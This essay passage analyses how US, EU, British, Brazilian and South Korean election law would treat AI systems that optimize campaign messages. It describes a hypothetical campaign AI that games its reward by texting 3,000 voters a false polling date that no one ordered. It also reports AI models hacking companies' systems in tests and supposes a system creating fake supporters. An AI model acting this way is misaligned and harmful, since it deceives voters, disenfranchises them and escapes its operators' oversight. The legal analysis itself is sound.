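States have more freedom to ban lies about voting procedures. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Congress has not passed a law aimed specifically at such messages. Federal prosecutors have instead used Section 241, an 1870 law that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure someone in the exercise of their rights.

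Federal prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey, who had about 51,000 Twitter followers, with conspiring to violate people's right to vote. Days before the 2016 presidential election, he had posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a phone number. About 5,000 people texted it. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal.

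The court found that prosecutors had not proved Mackey agreed with anyone to post the images. It did not rule that his posts were protected speech. Members of a private chat group had discussed similar images, but the group received more than 600 messages a day and only 12 concerned this plan. Prosecutors could not show that Mackey had seen any of the 12, and he said he had found the images on a public message board. Both sides accepted that he would not have violated Section 241 by posting them on his own.

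The appeals court left open whether Section 241 covers lies about voting. The trial court had let the case proceed, reasoning that the First Amendment permitted it. Mackey's lawyers warned that the government's theory would also criminalize lies about a candidate's record or endorsements, Lawfare reported before the reversal. That objection is weaker when the lie is about how to vote rather than about a candidate, because an official can check a stated voting method against the election rules.

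Federal law applies more easily to threats. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act bans intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting or trying to vote, and it applies to one person acting alone. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman paid for automated calls warning that police and debt collectors would use the records of people who voted by mail. A federal judge found them liable in 2023, and they later agreed to pay up to $1.25 million. A separate criminal law bans intimidating voters in federal elections, but prosecutors must prove that the sender meant to interfere with someone's vote.

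### A false polling date that nobody ordered

Suppose Marsh tells her system to raise her lead. It finds that messages about changed voting arrangements make her opponent's supporters less likely to say they will vote, which raises its reward. The day before the election, it texts 3,000 of them: "Voting in your village has moved to Wednesday." The vote is on Tuesday. No one at the campaign asked for the text or read it.

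An AI system cannot itself be guilty of a crime. The closest ruling on AI agents comes from a case in which Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal law against computer hacking. Perplexity is an AI company whose assistant buys things on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). If other courts reason the same way, a staff member and an AI agent could not form a conspiracy under Section 241, which requires at least two persons, and neither could two AI agents.

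The case then turns on what people knew. Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly deceive someone about the time, place or manner of an election with the intent to prevent them from voting. Virginia has a similar law about false information that the sender knows to be false. Under laws like these, the likely outcomes are:

| What happened at the campaign | Likely criminal liability |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew, and staff had told the system not to discuss voting dates | None |
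| Tests had produced false dates, and staff launched the system anyway | Uncertain: this is careless or reckless, but the laws require knowledge and intent |
| One person saw the texts and let them continue to keep people from voting | A state crime, if prosecutors can prove that aim |
| Two people agreed to let them continue for that reason | The same, and possibly a federal conspiracy |

The second row is the most worrying because a law that depends on knowledge gives campaigns a reason not to look at what their systems send. Courts limit this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But the doctrine doesn't cover a manager who never suspected anything, even if she checked nothing.

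Cases in which AI agents broke into computers support the same conclusion. According to Masnick, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies' systems during tests in 2026, the general view was that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably not broken the hacking law, partly because no person had decided to break in.

A person who orders deceptive election messages may also avoid prison. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the fake Biden calls. The FCC fined him $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, but in 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

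The companies behind the system might also be responsible. In the Amazon case, however, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes this holding as potentially giving AI developers some protection. By analogy, the campaign, not its vendor, would be responsible for the texts.

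The analogy is loose because a shopper tells the assistant what to buy, while Marsh gave her system only a goal and the system selected the lie. If a vendor picks the recipients, runs the system on its own computers and sets its reward, the vendor has more control over the message than Perplexity had over a purchase. The ruling also concerned a temporary order under a hacking law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to divide responsibility for AI agents.

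The texts might have been easier to challenge in civil court if they had been threatening. Several courts have held that Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act does not require proof that the sender meant to intimidate anyone. If the system had warned that police would check for unpaid fines at the polls, voters could have asked a judge to stop the campaign and order a correction, even if nobody had planned the message. It is unclear whether the law covers a text that gives a wrong date, since that does not frighten anyone.

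A quick correction may help voters more than a later trial. In the Mackey case, the company that controlled the phone number set up an automatic reply saying that the ad did not come from the Clinton campaign, and about 98% of the people who texted the number received that reply. Marsh's campaign would have the phone numbers of all 3,000 recipients and could text them the right date within minutes if someone noticed the mistake.

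### What campaigns remain free to do

No federal rule limits the reward a campaign can choose for its system. Marsh may tell hers to maximize her lead, even though that also rewards it when her opponent's supporters stay home. The system may also send those supporters true messages that make voting seem pointless, as long as it does not threaten them.

Marsh may run experiments on voters without their consent. Federal rules on research with human subjects mainly cover work that federal agencies conduct or fund. A university team might therefore need an ethics board's approval for a test that Marsh's system could run on 400,000 people the same afternoon without it.

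Federal law also places few limits on targeting. The United States has no general privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses, so they often do not cover campaign committees. The federal medical privacy law binds doctors, hospitals and insurers, so it would not stop Marsh's campaign from storing a guess about Mrs. Hale's health after she asks about the dialysis clinic. The European Union, by contrast, restricts the use of such data in political advertising.

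Federal rules also don't stop the system from promising the same $50 million to villages for buses and to towns for rent support. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not void an election because the winner had promised to cut his own salary, and left it largely to voters to judge what candidates promise. Voters can do that here only if they can compare the promises. Broadcasters must keep public files on the political advertising they sell, but no federal rule requires a campaign to publish its private texts, have a person approve them or record how its system chose the recipients. A voter who got the false polling date could show a reporter her own text, but she could not find out who else had received it.

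## The law in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and South Korea

The European Union regulates more of a vote-optimizing system than the United States does. One EU law limits the personal data that campaigns can use to choose who sees a political ad. Another, the AI Act, regulates the AI system itself, but its main duties for election systems do not apply until December 2027. Britain, Brazil and South Korea mostly regulate the messages, for example by requiring a sponsor's name or banning realistic fakes.

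### What counts as political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Any message by or for a party, candidate or campaign organization counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if its sender designed it to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, and it could plausibly do so. News coverage and personal opinions generally do not count. The regulation does not regulate the content of ads, so it would not stop Ellen Marsh's system from writing that her opponent cut 40 late buses when he cut 14.

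The transparency rules in the EU's political advertising regulation apply when someone provides a political advertising service, normally for money. The regulation's data rules apply only to online ads, but they also bind campaigns that do their own targeting, according to a draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025).

Suppose Marsh is running for office in an EU country. If her own staff run her texting agent, the transparency rules do not apply, because they exempt messages and phone calls that involve no advertising service. The transparency rules probably do apply if she hires a company to run it, as the Wisconsin group did. The data rules could apply in both cases, but only if the texts are "online" advertising, a term the regulation does not define. A message in an internet app fits that term more easily than an ordinary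 text does.

### Choosing voters by how persuadable they are

The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an ad only to certain people, or to exclude them. Picking recipients by predicted persuadability fits this definition. A campaign may do it online only if it meets three conditions:

1. Whoever controls the data collected it from the voters themselves.
2. The voters explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
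3. The targeting involves no profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, health, religion or ethnic origin.

Marsh therefore could not use data from a broker to target voters, and she could use their public posts only if they had agreed. She also could not target anyone she knew to be at least a year below voting age.

The ban on sensitive profiling is the hardest condition to meet, because it applies even when a voter consents. It also covers traits that a system infers from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is correct and whatever the campaign calls the category. Suppose Marsh's system predicts from Mrs. Hale's age, village and reading habits that she leans toward the opponent but might switch. Even if Marsh's staff see only a "persuadability score" of 72, that score includes a guess about her political opinions, so the system probably could not use it to target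 her. A score for her interest in late buses would be easier to defend if it were based only on an answer she gave for that purpose.

The boundary between permitted personalization and prohibited profiling is still unclear. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, consulted advertisers, publishers, researchers and campaigners while drafting guidelines. Participants found it hard to tell the two apart, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026).

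Requiring consent would also shrink the audience. Suppose Marsh has a million voters on her list and 3% of them agree to targeting. If 1.8% of the people she texts reply, the higher Wisconsin rate, and 2% of those who reply switch to her, texting the whole list would gain her 360 votes. Texting only the 30,000 who agreed would gain her 11, or 108 if they were ten times as likely to reply. Where the rules on unsolicited texts allow it, she would probably do better to send everyone the same untargeted message, since personal data added little to persuasion in most experiments.

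Parties can write to members and subscribers without meeting the three conditions, but only if they do not use personal data to select who gets which message. A newsletter would lose this exemption once a system began personalizing it. However, a party could apparently complete a round of the optimization loop by sending two versions to random halves of its list and then sending the more effective one to everybody, because a random split does not depend on anyone's traits. The regulation therefore restricts the use of personal data much more than the testing of messages.

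### Notices, records and fines

Where the transparency rules apply, each ad needs a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and discloses any targeting. A longer notice gives the cost, the source of the money and, where possible, the number of views. Publishers must generally keep these notices for seven years.

A campaign that targets people online must also explain which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used, what its targeting goals were and how it used AI. It has to keep records of its methods and publish the results of a yearly assessment of the risks to people's rights.

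Journalists, researchers, election observers, civil society groups and rival politicians can request much of this information. Marsh's opponent could learn, for example, that her system had aimed bus ads at villagers under 40, which would help him find attacks he would otherwise never see. But companies have up to a month to answer requests about an ad's notice and funding, so the answer could arrive after the election.

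Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income or budget, or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Fines for breaking the data rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU is also building a public archive of online political ads. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reported that a pilot version opened on October 12, 2026. Publishers do not have to use the archive until its official launch, and the Commission had not yet announced a launch date.

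### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

Google and Meta both stopped selling political ads in the EU shortly before the regulation applied in full. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote that the definition covered so many issues that Google could not reliably identify every political ad, and that there was no reliable data on local elections in all 27 countries. Google also expected important guidance to arrive only months before the deadline. The European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* on October 8, 2025, two days before the deadline.

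Meta objected more strongly to the limits on targeting. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company said it could either leave the market or offer a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users", with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. Meta also called the regulation a threat to personalized advertising, its main business, so its reasons went beyond legal uncertainty.

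Campaigns had few large alternatives. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that TikTok does not allow political ads and that X does not allow them in the EU. As a result, a campaign's system lost the automatic auctions that test ads and find people likely to click on them. The companies ended these auctions, which the regulation had only restricted.

### What followed in Hungary

Hungary's parliamentary election of April 12, 2026 was an early test of campaigning without these ads. According to *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), a review by the Hungarian think tank Political Capital, the ruling party Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, or 87% of all such spending in the country. Most of the ads disappeared after the two companies stopped running political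 ads.

Some political ads still got through Meta's ban. The civil liberties group Liberties, in *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), counted 456 ads from 20 Fidesz-affiliated pages in the six weeks to February 11. Meta had classified only 31% of them as political by February 13, and 71% by February 16. The opposition party Tisza ran no ads during those six weeks. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) found that 14 of Fidesz's 106 constituency candidates had advertised in January.

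AI-generated videos seemed to pass the filters more easily. A Facebook page called "Not Our War" published only AI videos that played on fear of war, and from February it aimed its ads only at five towns in the justice minister's constituency. By mid-February it had placed 129 ads, and Meta had removed 15 of them, reportedly for violent images rather than political content. The page had only a few hundred followers, but paid promotion brought some videos hundreds of thousands of views. None of the ads disclosed that AI had made them.

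Fidesz also tried to replace ads with unpaid posts. It organized about 60,000 supporters in a private Facebook group to like and share its content, but Political Capital found that this and similar groups extended its reach only modestly. Journalists uncovered about 2,000 fake pages and profiles that promoted Fidesz politicians. A shift from ads to unpaid posts would make a vote-optimizing system rely more on likes and shares as its reward, although they are poor proxies for votes. A system with permission to open accounts could raise that reward by creating fake supporters.

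Tisza won the election, and Fidesz got 36% of the vote. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that journalists at Lakmusz thought the end of political ads did more good than harm because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. This is plausible, but the election result doesn't prove it, because Tisza's posts were already drawing twice as many reactions as Fidesz's and nobody knows how the vote would have gone with ads.

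The withdrawal also made the remaining ads harder to study. Google closed its archive of political ads and hides any ads that break its ban, so researchers have to find them while they are still running.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The classification does not cover systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organize or optimize a campaign "from an administrative or logistical point of view".

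A company that builds a high-risk system has to identify and reduce its risks, test its accuracy and register it in an EU database. It must also design the system to keep logs automatically and to let a person oversee and stop it. The campaign using the system has to keep the logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee the system, but that person does not have to approve each message. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

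These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems on the market by then will mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

The table applies the law to tools that Marsh might use. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on the exception.

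| Tool | Do voters see its output? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that texts voters | Yes | Yes |
| A campaign writing model whose texts staff approve | Yes, after approval | Probably |
| A reward model that ranks drafts for staff | No | Probably not |
| A model that scores voters' persuadability | No, they see only the resulting texts | Probably not, but the data rules apply |
| One system that does all of these | Yes | Yes |

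The texting agent is the clearest case. Its legal status depends on the purpose that appears in the vendor's instructions and advertising, even if the vendor calls it educational, as the Wisconsin group described its assistant. If Marsh's staff turned a general-purpose chatbot into an agent for winning votes, the campaign would take on the builder's duties.

The law also lets builders argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. They cannot argue this for a system that profiles people, such as an agent that adapts its texts to a file on Mrs. Hale.

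The internal testing tool is harder to classify. Marsh's staff see its scores and voters don't, which favors the exception. But choosing the most persuasive of 20 texts is more than administration or logistics, and the choice determines what voters read. If regulators accept the exception anyway, a vendor could avoid the high-risk duties for the tool that learns what wins votes by selling it separately from the texting agent, which would still be subject to them.

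### Manipulation, chatbots and data protection

Some parts of the AI Act already apply, including a ban since February 2025 on AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

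The ban covers the effect of a technique as well as its objective. This could matter if Marsh's system, without anyone knowing, told voters that the election had moved to Wednesday. American laws on such messages usually require proof of what a person knew or intended, but under this ban a regulator could point to the votes people lost. Marsh could reply that a deceptive technique is banned only if it is "purposefully" deceptive, and that no one had chosen this one. It is also uncertain whether merely changing someone's vote counts as significant harm. Ordinary persuasion with true arguments is legal.

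Since August 2026, companies that make chatbots must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Marsh's agent would have to say that it is an AI, although labels have not made AI-written policy messages less persuasive in experiments.

The EU's general data protection law applies to text messages even if they are not online advertising. It treats data about health and political opinions as sensitive, so after Mrs. Hale asked about the dialysis clinic, Marsh would normally need her explicit consent to store a guess about her illness. Parties have more freedom with data about their members and regular contacts. People can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the sender must then stop using it for that purpose.

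### Britain: names on messages

Britain requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint, a line with the name and address of whoever is responsible for it. The Elections Act 2022 extended an older rule for leaflets to cover online ads and many unpaid posts by parties and candidates. An imprint would show that an ad came from Marsh, but not that an AI wrote it or why a particular voter got it.

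Other British rules would restrict Marsh more. The data protection regulator treats campaign texts as direct marketing, which requires the recipient's consent, so she could not text a million strangers as the Wisconsin group did. Britain also limits campaign spending, which restrains competition between two well-funded systems. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) notes that Britain bans paid political ads on television and radio but not online.

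The Representation of the People Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2026, would lower the voting age to 16 and tighten the rules on donations. Neither change would affect how an AI system writes or tests election messages.

### Brazil: limits on imitation

In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court writes detailed campaign rules and judges disputes. Since 2024, it has required labels on AI-generated campaign content and banned deepfakes that harm or favor a candidate. A candidate who uses such a deepfake can lose the right to run, or the seat if already elected. A system's designers would have to weigh that risk far more heavily than a fine, because it can cancel an election victory.

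The court's rules allow a campaign to use a chatbot if it discloses the AI, but the chatbot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. That would rule out a product like IONCandidate, which answers in the candidate's voice, though an assistant like the one in Wisconsin could comply. Brazil also bans mass messaging to people who have not agreed to it.

The court tightened its rules in March 2026 for the general election that October. It banned new AI-generated content showing candidates or other public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labeled. It also barred AI companies from letting their chatbots recommend candidates, even when a user asks. This second rule applies beyond campaigns, to the general-purpose assistants that voters consult on their own.

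### South Korea: a 90-day ban

South Korea bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated audio, images and video during the 90 days before an election. For the local elections of June 3, 2026, the ban began on March 5. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns can use such material if they label it.

The ban applies even if the material is labelled and its message is true. Marsh could not publish a realistic AI video of herself reading out her actual bus policy during the ban. But her system could still write, test and send plain texts, because the ban covers only material that people could mistake for a real recording or picture.

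### Which rules reach the reward

| Law | What it mainly limits | An AI-written text about late buses | Effect on the reward or learning loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Personal data, with disclosure | Legal, but online targeting needs consent | Campaigns disclose targeting goals; random tests of messages remain legal |
| EU AI Act | The system itself | Legal, with extra duties for the agent from December 2027 | Builders document the reward and control feedback loops |
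| British rules | Undisclosed sponsors and unsolicited texts | Legal with the recipient's consent | None |
| Brazilian rules | Fakes and undisclosed AI | Legal with a label and the recipient's consent | None directly |
| South Korean ban | Realistic AI audio, images and video | Not covered | None |

None of these laws specifies which reward a campaign must use. The AI Act comes closest, because the builder of a high-risk system must record what the system is designed to optimize. If the record for Marsh's system listed the goal as "her lead over her opponent", a regulator could see that the system is rewarded when the opponent's supporters stay home. The builder would also have to address that risk, because the Act requires builders to consider people's fundamental rights. But voters would not see this record, and builders generally check their own compliance without outside inspection.

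The AI Act also covers high-risk systems that keep learning after launch. Their builders must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort what the systems learn next. Marsh's system could develop this problem if it sent more texts about buses because bus riders kept replying. However, a builder does not need a new assessment for changes that it planned and documented in the first one. A builder that described its learning method in advance could therefore let the system change its messages throughout the campaign.

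Some participants at the EDPB event proposed records that would let authorities reconstruct a whole campaign, from data collection to the delivery of each ad. These records could show how targeting developed over time, but they could expose a harmful reward only if they also included the scores the system gave its messages.

### Free speech, small parties and enforcement

The broadest content bans raise the most obvious free speech objection. South Korea's ban covers honest, labeled videos as well as fakes, and could prohibit satire that supports or attacks a candidate. Its defenders can answer that voters may miss a label and that a fake released days before an election leaves little time for a correction. The ban is also temporary, and candidates can still say the same things in other ways.

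The EU's rules led to the loss of lawful speech even though the EU avoided judging the content of ads. Meta's withdrawal covers ads on social issues as well as elections, so a charity can no longer pay Meta to promote a message about a proposed law. Participants at the EDPB event warned that people might hear less about elections and local initiatives.

Small parties may suffer most from the loss of online ads. Kroeber-Riel argued that cheap digital ads are especially useful to smaller campaigns. Google sold those ads, but there is a separate reason to take the argument seriously, which is that a new party has few followers to share its posts. In Hungary, by contrast, the party that had spent the most on ads lost the most advertising when they were withdrawn. Tisza could manage without ads because its posts were already popular, an advantage not every opposition party would have.

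Compliance costs are also harder for small organizations to bear. Suppose documenting and testing a texting agent under the AI Act costs €100,000. A vendor with 50 clients could charge each €2,000, while a small party that built its own agent would pay the full amount. The law could therefore push campaigns toward a few large vendors, which would then collect the most data on what persuades voters.

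Enforcement has been weak so far. In January 2026, Hungary's justice ministry said it had no data on which authority would enforce the political advertising regulation or what the penalties would be. With the election less than three months away, Liberties concluded that nobody in Hungary had clear power to punish violations.

Private conversations would be harder to police than the Hungarian ads, which researchers could look up in Meta's public library while they ran. A regulator would need an agent's logs to find out what it had told voters, and the AI Act does not require anyone to keep such logs before December 2027.
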